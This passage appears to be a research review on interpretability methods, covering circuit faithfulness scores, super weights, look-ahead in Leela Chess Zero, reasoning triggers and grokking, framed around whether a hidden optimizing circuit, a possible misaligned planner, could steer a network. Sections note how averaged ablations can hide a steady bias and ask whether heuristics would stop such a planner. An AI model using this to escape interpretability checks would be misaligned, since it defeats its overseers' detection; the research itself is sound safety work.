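The simplest measure of a component's control over the output is how much it adds directly to the logits. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, calculated this for models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Their prompts listed up to twelve short sentences, each followed by a label, such as "foo" after pleasant remarks and "bar" after complaints, and ended with a new sentence for the model to label. On each prompt, the contributions of all the components added up to the answer's logit to within 0.05. No attention head contributed more than 0.2, so a lead of 1.3 needed at least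 seven heads.

Measuring only direct contributions misses components that act through others. In the same models, about twenty middle-layer heads store the type of the preceding sentence at each label's position. Later heads use this information to find the right label. The stored information adds nothing directly to the final logits, but the heads that store it account for 64% to 92% of the effect of changing a sentence's type.

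Ablation and activation patching capture indirect effects, and patching works in two directions. Researchers can run the network on the original prompt but give the circuit its activity from a contrasting prompt. The resulting drop in the behavior measures how much it depends on the circuit (necessity). They can also run the contrasting prompt and restore the circuit's original activity, which measures how much of the behavior the circuit can bring back (sufficiency).

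Two further tests compare the circuit with the rest of the network. Faithfulness measures how well the circuit reproduces the behavior when researchers ablate everything else. Completeness measures how little of the behavior remains when they ablate the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, define faithfulness as

(*m*(circuit alone) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole network) − *m*(nothing)).

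Here *m* is the right answer's lead in logits, and "nothing" is the network with every component ablated. The completeness score in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies the same idea to the network without the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

These scores don't have to add up to 100%, though people easily read them as shares of a whole. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a circuit of 11 neurons that helps a small language model predict the word "eat". The circuit alone gave the word 95% of its original probability, and the model without the circuit still gave it 20%.

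To see how far apart the two scores can be, suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits in the intact network and by 0 when researchers ablate everything.

| How the circuit relates to the rest | Circuit alone | Network without the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Another part can do the same job | 100% | 100% |
| The circuit works only together with another part | 0% | 0% |
| The circuit adds 4 and another part subtracts 1 | 133% | −33% |

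Real networks contain all three arrangements. When Wang and colleagues removed the main heads that copy the name in GPT-2 small, the right name's lead fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes cases where neither a circuit nor the rest of the network can reproduce the behavior alone. The models that Gao and Gao studied have about two dozen "brake" heads, which push against the most recent label, and removing them nearly tripled the right label's lead.

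Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition of completeness, under which a circuit and the full network should still behave alike after researchers remove the same heads from both. Their circuit for the Mary-and-John task had 26 heads and kept 87% of the lead when it ran alone. It also matched the network well when they removed random heads or groups of similar heads. But when they searched for the worst combinations of heads to remove, they found some that left the two 3.09 logits apart, almost as much as the original lead.

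### Why the percentages disagree

The figure of 87% also depends on how Wang and colleagues did the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. They ablated connections instead of whole heads, substituted activity from another prompt instead of an average, or ablated every position instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best matched the original description of the circuit, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

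The result even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full network's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the average leads gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 138%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method also gave a higher score for the real circuit. The circuit's scores also varied so much between prompts that it matched the network on average but not on many individual sentences.

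The replacement value determines what counts as part of the task. Replacing a component's activity with its average removes what varies between prompts and keeps what is constant. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose correct algorithm they knew. One of its connections carries information about word positions, which is the same for every input. This connection counts as essential if researchers replace its signal with zero, but as unnecessary if they replace it with the signal from another input.

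Replacing a circuit's activity with its average could hide a steady bias. If an optimizing circuit added 1 to option B's score on every prompt, the average would still add 1, and the circuit would seem to have no influence. Setting its activity to zero would remove the bias, but can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use, so that some of the change in output comes from the disruption.

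Backup components can even reverse which heads appear more important. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured the heads that copy the name in GPT-2 small. With ordinary patching, the backup heads scored 0.74 and the main heads 0.14. When the researchers held samples of later heads at their original activity, so that those heads could not make up for the loss, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

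Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different goals: finding the components that help the network do a task, and finding every component with a strong effect, including those that make the network worse at it. The benchmark therefore has two scores, each combining results from circuits of many sizes. One rewards a circuit that does better than the full network, while the other penalizes any difference from it. The second is better suited to finding an optimizing part with its own objective, because that part might make the right answer less likely, and a search for helpful components would then leave it out.

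On this second score, where 0 is perfect, the best methods reached 0.01 on the Mary-and-John task in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.18 on hard science questions. Random circuits scored 0.74 on both. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition built on the benchmark, methods that filtered out components with unstable effects did particularly well. Such filtering makes sense for describing typical behavior, but it could discard a circuit that matters on only a few inputs.

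A circuit's score may not carry over to a slightly different version of the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a GPT-2 circuit found using Mary-and-John sentences with filler text scored 0.33 on plain sentences with two people and −0.18 on sentences with three.

The scores are still meaningful. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for instance, each of 75 circuits did better than 100 random sets of connections of the same size. But a claim like "this circuit controls 87% of the output" is hard to interpret without knowing the prompts, the replacement values and the type of ablation.

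### Parts the network can't work without

If removing a part does a lot of damage, that may only be because the part supports everything the network does. To correct for this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the task in question. The most extreme cases of concentrated influence would score low on this measure, because they involve parts that nearly all tasks need.

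*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-7B depends heavily on one of its roughly 7 billion weights, which the paper calls a "super weight". Setting it to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on seven tests from 70% to 35%, about what guessing would give, and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other weights, including some larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

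The super weight is in an early layer and produces one extremely large value that the residual stream carries through the rest of the network. Restoring this value after removing the weight brought accuracy back to only about 50%, so the weight's effect comes only partly from this value.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by removing between one and six weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. In five other models they removed the largest weights, and nothing happened. They take this as evidence that the phenomenon isn't universal. But Yu and colleagues located super weights by the unusual activity these weights cause, and noted that they aren't always the largest, so the second group of models may have super weights that weren't removed.

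Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, found a similar dependence on small groups of "keystone neurons". They gave each model four prompts, which covered general knowledge, math, code and languages other than English. Then they selected neurons that were among the most active on all four and removed more and more of them until the model collapsed. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct this took 90 neurons, or 0.0072% of the total. (Ji and colleagues count each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron.)

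| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | General knowledge | Math | Multilingual math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 71% | 50% | 79% | 53% |
| Without 90 random neurons | 71% | 49% | 77% | 55% |
| Without 90 keystone neurons | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing the neurons' activity with its average also reduced every score to zero, so the model depends on how their activity varies. Different sets of prompts led to mostly the same neurons.

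The scores of zero probably exaggerate how much the models lost. The general-knowledge test has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, and a score of 0% suggests the model stopped producing readable answers. Another model, Qwen3-8B, also scored 0% on all four tests without its keystone neurons, but its perplexity on ordinary web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, so it could still predict text fairly well. Mixture-of-experts models may also depend on a few components. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts play a pivotal role.

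These results show that a small part of a large network can be indispensable, but not that it can steer the network.

### Breaking a network and directing it

A part can steer a network if, and only if, changing the part's activity in different ways leads to different, predictable outcomes while the network's other abilities keep working. Llama-7B's super weight does not meet this standard. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9%. Removing the weight also shifts probability to common words and punctuation on other prompts. Making it larger improves accuracy slightly at best. Adjusting this weight alone could not make the model write "mild" after the winter prompt and "cold" after others.

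Keystone neurons are a less clear case, because training them can change the model's behavior. When Ji and colleagues trained only the weights of these neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its accuracy at classifying harmful text rose from 71% to 83%, compared with 76% when they trained every weight. In a separate experiment, training only these neurons on math raised the score on one math test from 49.6% to 51.2%. Training every weight on the same data lowered it to 31.4%, so the gap reflects a poor training run more than the effect of keystone neurons. Still, the improvement in classification shows that training a tiny set of neurons can be enough to teach a model a task, as training some small added components can.

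An experiment on super weights had the opposite result. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 to 8,192 highest-ranked weights in OLMo-1B, and accuracy on a science test fell from 61% to about 25%, which is chance. Training 4,096 random weights in the same type of layer raised accuracy from 61% to 64%, though they tried this only once. Most of the highest-ranked weights can't be super weights in the original sense, since Yu and colleagues found at most six in any model. But the experiment shows that the weights a network depends on most aren't necessarily the best ones for changing its behavior.

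The training procedure determined what the keystone neurons do. To steer the network, a part would instead have to change the outcome through its own activity, with the weights fixed. The best test is to replace that activity with what it would be if the part were optimizing for another outcome, and see whether the network produces that outcome.

Gao and Gao ran a test of this kind on their label-finding circuit. They replaced the information that later heads read at each label with the information from a prompt in which "foo" and "bar" were swapped. Swapping the labels in the prompt itself reverses the answer. In Qwen3-4B, making the replacement in nine of the 36 layers produced 86% of that effect. Those layers have 72 channels for such information, and three of the channels carried about half of the effect. A small part of a network can therefore strongly influence which of two answers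 the network gives, without harming its ability to answer.

The second part of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark measures whether changing an intermediate step in a model's computation changes its answer as predicted. To add 17 and 25, a person carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens. If a model does the same, replacing its carry signal with the "no carry" signal from 30 + 47 should make it answer 32 instead of 42. The benchmark's best method for this task produced the predicted answer 65% of the time in the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The method was trained to find the signal that makes the swap work, so this figure better reflects how much control is possible than how much the signal normally has.

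The Sokoban network passes a similar test for plans, since changing its stored route makes it push a box another way. But a part can pass without making any decision. The label-finding circuit, for example, strongly controls the answer but only looks up the label that followed similar sentences. For an optimizing part to steer, its own comparison of outcomes has to set the activity that directs the rest of the network, and that activity has to be strong enough at its normal level to change the output. If researchers have to multiply it by five before the output changes, as they did with some plans in the smaller Qwen-3 models, the part is connected to the output but the heuristics normally outweigh it.

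## When planning and heuristics disagree, which decides?

The best-studied conflicts between planning and heuristics come from the chess program Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, which normally pairs a neural network with a hand-written search. The network's policy head gives every legal move a probability, and its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Researchers have mostly studied the network with the search switched off, so it plays the move with the highest probability, and any planning has to happen inside its 15 layers.

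### Look-ahead in Leela

Leela's network has a separate stream of activity for each of the 64 squares, as a language model has for each token, so researchers can look for a future move on the square where the piece would land. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) started with about 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one winning line. They kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a much smaller network did not. In one, White's knight moves to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third move, counting both players' moves.

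Several experiments suggest that the third move affects Leela's choice of the first:

- Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each board that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the smaller network. Then they patched activity from the altered board into a run on the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, doing this on the third move's square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect on any unrelated square averaged 0.55.
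- One attention head in layer 12 carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Cutting this single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together did much less.
- Dozens of other heads link squares in the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In puzzles with longer lines, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the third move's square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles.
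- A probe could read the third move's square from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

These experiments follow a single line of play, whereas an optimizer compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) therefore selected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, which is some evidence that it compares them. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although a probe read the seventh poorly. The mechanism varies with the type of position. For example, the head in layer 12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate. Cruz could not determine whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns, so "look-ahead" is a safer term than "search".

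### Reading out a move after every layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, investigated whether the moves that look-ahead finds reach the output. They used a version of the logit lens, a method that shows what a network would answer if it stopped early:

1. Run the network normally up to a chosen layer.
2. Set everything that the later layers would add to zero.
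3. Keep the later steps that rescale the running total, because the policy head expects a rescaled input.
4. Feed the result to the ordinary policy head and see which move comes out on top.

The method involves no extra training, because a decoder trained to translate the middle layers would learn to reproduce the final output, which would hide the disagreements the researchers were looking for.

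When the readouts played one another in a tournament, the rating rose only from 993 after layer 5 to 1,082 after layer 10, then to 1,670 after layer 13, the second-to-last layer (the numbering starts at 0), and 2,268 for the complete network. The top move often changes between layers, even in puzzles that Leela solves. In one, the winning knight sacrifice ranked first after layer 6. It ranked below a losing queen check after layers 9 and 10 and below a rook move after layer 12, but the complete network gave it a probability of 88%.

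### Solutions that disappear

In 8,648 hard puzzles, the network ranked the correct first move highest after some earlier layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". They included a puzzle only if the complete network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the preceding moves had been played. The network could therefore complete the win if given the correct first move, which it did not choose itself.

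About 87% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and most begin with a check or a capture. In 68% of cases, Leela played a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and in about half of those the player needs only two moves.

Each layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention part, so the last feed-forward part must have demoted it. The phenomenon also appears in Leela networks of other sizes.

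These cases are evidence that heuristics overrode look-ahead only if look-ahead had found the right move, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Patching had a clear effect at the third move's square in 86% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for it.

The researchers also tested whether the right move depended on look-ahead. In 2,068 puzzles with signs of look-ahead, the network ranked the right move first just before the last layer. Cutting the connection in the layer-12 head removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when the researchers cut all the head's other connections. Cutting a similar connection in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are minimum figures, because the information may also travel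 by other routes. But in the remaining puzzles, an aggressive heuristic such as "give check" could have put the right move first, and the conflict would then be between two heuristics.

The value head's ratings are another sign that the network could recognize the win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the right move higher than the one after Leela's move. But before either move, it gave the player only a 22% chance of winning on average, compared with 76% after the right move.

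### A preference for safe play

To find out what displaced the right moves, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed scoring rules from Stockfish 8, an older chess program. These rules rate features of a position such as the safety of the king. A layer's preference for a feature is the average change in its score, weighted by the probability that the layer gives each move:

preference = Σ *p*(move) × (score after the move − score before it).

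Suppose a layer gives 70% probability to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 30% to a move that lowers it by 20. Its preference for king safety is the weighted average, 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. By this measure, the early and middle layers favored attacking moves, while the late layers shifted toward protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then tested whether this shift causes the lost solutions. They used ordinary games to calculate which change in the network's activity would most increase its preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activity in the opposite direction after layer 13, just before the last layer. This raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.5% on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, which they had also used to choose the settings. The network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed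 129 it had solved. With the same settings, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set. Pushing the activity in random directions helped far less.

The 71.7% figure probably overstates how often the push let the network play a solution that look-ahead had found, because the push also solved 34% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. It makes the network play more aggressively, which tends to help in puzzles because their solutions are so often sacrifices. A push in layer 2 gives more specific evidence, because about three quarters of the right move's gain in log odds appeared only in the last layer. This suggests that the push mainly weakened the override. How the last layer implements its preference for safety is still unknown.

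### How often do heuristics win?

Sandmann and colleagues compared the 8,648 forgotten puzzles with 23,601 solved ones. Forgotten puzzles make up 27% of the total, but this share does not measure how often heuristics overrule look-ahead, because the two sets were selected by different criteria. Under the criteria of Jenner and colleagues, a puzzle counts as solved if Leela gives the right first move a probability of at least 50%. A puzzle counts as forgotten if that move ranks first at any earlier layer but not in the final output. Both sets therefore leave out puzzles that Leela solves with a probability of, for example, 40%, as well as puzzles that no layer solves. The papers also give different cutoffs for how badly the smaller network must do.

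Both sets also consist of unusually hard tactical positions. The results for the general set imply that about 450 of its 10,000 puzzles, or 4.5%, were forgotten. This is a better estimate of how often Leela loses a solution in puzzles, though not in ordinary games. The forgotten puzzles make up about two fifths of all those the network failed. The 4.5% still doesn't measure how often heuristics decide the move when they conflict with look-ahead. Measuring that would require a set of positions where the two favor different moves, chosen without regard to which move Leela plays.

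The last layer also corrects many mistakes. Just before it, the network ranked the right move first in 44% of the forgotten puzzles and 77% of the solved ones. Across these two sets, the last layer replaced about 3,800 right answers with wrong ones and corrected about 5,500 wrong ones. It adds about 600 rating points, so the network would lose far more games without it than it loses because of the override.

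### Would heuristics stop a misaligned planner?

In Leela, heuristics can overrule look-ahead even when look-ahead has found a forced win. This weakens the argument that a planner would take control simply because it is more capable than the parts around it, although the override in Leela was a mistake.

Leela's policy head is trained to match the share of visits that the hand-written search gives each move. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, with the settings used in training, and the right move received 93% of the visits on average. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the policy head toward the sacrifice, but they most likely never came up. Leela probably learned to prefer cautious moves because they usually work in its training games, and it applies the same preference in rare positions where they fail.

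So the last layer favored one style of move over another, rather than detecting a bad goal and blocking it. Heuristics like these could stop a harmful plan that begins with a drastic step, but they could equally stop a helpful one, and they would do little against a harmful plan made of ordinary-looking steps. They are also unreliable in situations that training didn't cover, which is where a misaligned planner would be most dangerous.

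The order of the components matters as well. Inside the network, the last feed-forward part acts after look-ahead has finished, so look-ahead can't respond. In the complete chess engine, the hand-written search acts after the network. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *Q* is the average result found so far for the move, *P* is the probability from the policy head, *N* is the total number of visits to the position's moves, *n* is the number of visits to this move, and *c* is a slowly growing factor. The network's heuristics enter through *P*. As the search visits a move more often, *n* grows and *P* matters less relative to *Q*. The table shows how often the engine found the right move in the forgotten puzzles, using either the complete policy or the readout from just before the last layer.

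| Positions searched | Complete policy | Policy before the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 44% |
| 8 | 54% | 75% |
| 128 | 92% | 95% |
| 2,048 | 99% | 99% |

With enough search, the heuristics only delay the right move. Similarly, a planner that makes the final decision and has enough computation could overcome heuristics elsewhere in the network that weigh against its choice, whether its goal was good or bad.

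Sandmann and colleagues point out that language models lack this kind of correction when they learn to reason. A model writes several chains of reasoning, and training reinforces those that reach a correct answer. If the model's heuristics make the correct chain very unlikely, the model may never write it, so training can't reinforce it.

### What switches reasoning on in language models?

Leela runs look-ahead and heuristics in the same pass. When a language model can reason in writing, something must also determine whether it does so or answers directly, a process neuroscientists call arbitration. Written reasoning can include parts of search, such as setting subgoals and backtracking, but it isn't always search.

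Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared nine "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, with the base models they came from. They wanted to separate the operations of reasoning from the timing of those operations, so they built a hybrid for each pair:

1. The base model and the thinking model both predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes it.
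2. If they disagree, a classifier reads the thinking model's activity and picks one of 5 to 15 operations, such as checking a result.
3. The hybrid adds a vector for that operation to the base model's activity, and the base model writes the token.

Four of the thinking models were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Their hybrids closed about 76% of the gap in math scores between the base and thinking models, while steering only 5% to 12% of the tokens. On one math test, the largest base model scored 61%, its hybrid 82% and the thinking model 96%. The other five thinking models had learned at least partly by imitating examples of reasoning, and their hybrids closed only about 11% of the gap.

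Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has. The classifier they use to choose operations works like a heuristic, since it doesn't compare the results of different operations. If thinking models choose operations the same way, heuristics determine when their deliberate reasoning runs.

However, the hybrid gets a lot of help from the thinking model, which runs alongside it at every token and also influences how strongly to steer. But picking the operation at random in two of the pairs reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, so the choice of operation matters. The experiments cover only math.

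A much smaller intervention can start the reasoning. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer math word problems directly and switched on a single internal feature at the first generated token.

| Model | Direct answer | With the feature switched on | Prompt asks for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
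| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 89% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 73% | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35% | 60% | 61% |

The feature even overrode an instruction in the Qwen3 prompts not to think. It is normally most active at the start of an answer and then fades, so it seems to trigger reasoning rather than carry it out, which probably involves more features. When He and colleagues suppressed 25 related features in Qwen3-4B throughout the answer, accuracy with a reasoning prompt fell from 61% to 12%, although the answers stayed about as long.

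The trigger may sometimes be just a choice of words. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that, in the last layer, vectors trained to improve math reasoning mostly make openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Starting the answer with such a word produced much of the same improvement in a Qwen model, but less in a Llama model. One early token, even one produced by a simple habit, can therefore strongly influence how a model works through a problem.

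Some models have a prompt marker that turns reasoning on or off, but it works only partially. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B solved 63% of the problems in a hard math competition with reasoning on, using an average of 11,394 tokens. With reasoning off, it solved 24% but still used 4,062 tokens, because it kept reasoning in its answers. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) attributes this leakage partly to feed-forward weights that both modes share. Separating the modes in the network's architecture made the answers shorter and greatly reduced the leakage. When the modes share weights, turning reasoning off may not stop a planner that normally works in reasoning mode from affecting the model's answers.

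## Does training strengthen an optimizing circuit or weaken it?

Gradient descent adjusts a search and the heuristics around it at the same time, so the balance between them can change throughout training. Researchers have studied this kind of competition mostly in small networks that can solve a task either by storing answers or by using a general method. Like a search, these general methods use one mechanism for every case, including cases that training never covered, though they aren't searches themselves.

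### Why a general method can replace stored answers

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trained small transformers on modular addition. The network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers train it on some of the 12,769 possible problems and test it on others. At first it gets every training problem right but does badly on new ones. Much later it learns to solve those too, which researchers call grokking. In one run, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, but the error on new problems started to fall only around step 3,500.

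Varma and colleagues explain grokking as a shift from a memorizing circuit to a general one, which represents numbers as rotations around a circle. The memorizing circuit dominates early on only because the network learns it faster. Even when every training answer is right, the network can reduce its loss by making the right answers' logits larger. That normally takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. The general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces the same logits with smaller weights. Gradient descent can therefore lower the sum of loss and penalty by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

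The researchers checked this reasoning in a simulation with two ready-made circuits. When they made the general circuit less efficient than the memorizing one, it never grew. When both circuits could develop at the same speed, the simulated network generalized without a delay.

### How two circuits divide the output

The same model shows how much of the output each circuit should end up with. Suppose two circuits produce identical logits on all the training data when each has strength 1. At strengths *w*₁ and *w*₂, the network's logits are *w*₁ + *w*₂ times as large. Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the circuits' parameter norms at strength 1, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The penalty from weight decay is then proportional to

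(*w*₁^(1/κ) *P*₁)² + (*w*₂^(1/κ) *P*₂)².

A circuit's κ is the number for which doubling all the circuit's weights multiplies its output by 2^κ. In a simple network without constant terms, κ equals the number of layers.

Suppose the second circuit needs twice the norm, so *P*₁ = 1 and *P*₂ = 2, and the strengths must add up to 1. If κ = 1, the penalty is *w*₁² + 4*w*₂². The penalty is 1 if the efficient circuit has all the strength, and it falls to its minimum of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8 if that circuit has four fifths. Sharing lowers the total because doubling a circuit's output quadruples its penalty, so the first bit of output from the inefficient circuit adds very little.

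If κ = 2, the penalty becomes *w*₁ + 4*w*₂. Output from the second circuit now adds four times as much to the penalty as the same output from the first, at every strength, so the best solution doesn't use the second circuit. For κ below 2, Varma and colleagues prove that each circuit's best strength is proportional to *P*^(−2κ/(2 − κ)). For κ of 2 or more, the best solution uses only the most efficient circuit.

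| κ | Efficient circuit's share of the output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 1.2 | 89% |
| 1.5 | 98% |
| 2 or more | 100% |

A search that needed twice the norm of equally good heuristics would therefore keep a fifth of the output at κ = 1 and none at κ ≥ 2. If it needed half the norm, these shares would be reversed. Since a search probably takes several layers, the κ ≥ 2 case, where one side produces all the output, may be more relevant.

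But the theorem assumes that the circuits agree on all the training data. If the search finds better moves than the heuristics in some training positions, it reduces the error there, and training can preserve the search even if it is inefficient. The theorem also gives the best division of the output between circuits, but gradient descent may not reach it. When κ is above 2, the penalty rises most steeply for a circuit whose strength is close to zero. A more efficient circuit that forms later could then fail to grow stronger, and the first circuit would continue to produce the whole output.

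### The amount of data decides which circuit is efficient

A memorizing circuit needs more weight for each problem it stores, while a general circuit needs the same weight however many problems it solves. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by measuring each kind of circuit alone. They trained some networks on random answers, which no rule can predict, so the networks could only memorize. In these networks, the weight norm needed to produce a given logit rose with the number of problems. It stayed flat in networks that used only the general method.

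There should therefore be a critical dataset size, below which memorizing is more efficient. This led to two predictions that the researchers then tested:

- **Ungrokking.** They took a network that had learned the general method and continued training it on a small subset of the same problems. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other problems fell from 100% to almost zero. The size at which this happened didn't depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicted.
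- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient and might share the output. Out of 200 runs, at least six ended with clearly intermediate accuracy on new problems. Others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of passes through the data before they generalized fully.

An established circuit can evidently survive on less training data than it needed to form. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 problems reached roughly 70% accuracy on new ones, while networks that already had the general method kept about the same accuracy when trained on only 800 to 1,000. If the same is true of a planner, further training on a somewhat narrower set of tasks might leave it in place, but training on a very narrow set could replace it with stored responses.

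By this reasoning, weight decay favors search when training covers many situations that one procedure can handle, and it favors stored responses when the same few situations keep recurring. The toy model from Hubinger and colleagues, with its *N* kinds of situation, led to the same conclusion. However, heuristics can be general too. The rule "block two in a row" works on boards the network has never seen, and it needs a much simpler circuit than a search does.

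### Does weight decay cause the change?

Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, though usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent also favors efficient circuits for some reason other than weight decay.

In most later measurements, too, weights shrink as networks grok. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that the weight norm was lower at generalization than at memorization in all 14 runs with a real delay between the two. Networks whose norm fell faster generalized sooner. According to *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), grokking happens close to a critical norm. With strong weight decay, this norm was about 49 across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to reach it varied sevenfold.

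But the weights don't have to shrink for a network to learn the general method. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks trained without weight decay learned it while their weight norm kept rising. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) raises the possibility that finding a general solution allows a network to shrink its weights, rather than the reverse. Its experiments suggest that the size of each update relative to the weights matters more than the norm. Efficiency is therefore one influence on which circuit training strengthens, and turning off weight decay would not reliably prevent a general circuit from forming.

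The training method also affects how many neurons the winning circuit uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared ways of training a language model with 30 million weights. One common combination of methods left 24% of the units in the model's feed-forward layers nearly unused. Balancing the decay of each unit reduced this to 1.3% and lowered the error. The training method, as well as the task, may affect whether a planner is concentrated in a few neurons that researchers could remove or spread over many.

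### A general method that training later discards

In some experiments the general method comes first and then fades. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labeled characters and a third to label, which always belonged to the same class as one of the first two. A network could find the matching character in the prompt and copy its label (in-context learning). It could also store the labels in its weights, because each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training.

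To test which strategy a network used, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. A network relying on the prompt gives the swapped label, while one relying on memory gives the label from training. Networks first relied on the prompt. Between about 3 million and 20 million training prompts, the two strategies coexisted, and after that memory dominated. The final strategy was a hybrid in which the network used its memory only to choose between the two labels in the prompt. If the right label was missing, the network did little better than chance.

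The two strategies competed for the first layer but shared the second, where heads find the right label and copy it to the output in both cases. Heads in the first layer had been attaching information about each character to the label after it, but later attended mainly to their own position. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved almost as before, except the ones from the very start of training. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the network's preference between the strategies stopped changing.

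Sharing also helped in-context learning to form. When labels changed from prompt to prompt, so memorizing them didn't help, new networks struggled to learn anything. They learned quickly if the researchers gave them the finished second layer of a network that had ended up relying on memory. But once the memory strategy had fully formed, training on the original data no longer produced in-context learning.

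Singh and colleagues summarize the contest in a toy model, which can be written as

loss = (*E*₁ + μ) × *E*₂ + α‖*a*‖²‖*d*‖².

*E*₁ is the error of in-context learning and *E*₂ is the error of the memory strategy. The two strategies share two components, and each also has its own, *a* for in-context learning and *d* for memory. The last term penalizes having both *a* and *d*, as if they needed the same space. In-context learning forms faster because *a* has 20 numbers and *d* has 160. If μ is above zero, even perfect in-context learning leaves a loss of μ*E*₂, so training keeps building *d* and eventually removes *a*. If μ is zero, perfect in-context learning leaves no error to remove, so the strategy that formed first stays.

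This suggested a way to preserve in-context learning. Normally the prompt contained a different drawing of the character to be labeled, which made matching harder. When the two drawings were identical, in-context learning persisted in the small networks and showed no sign of fading in 12-layer ones.

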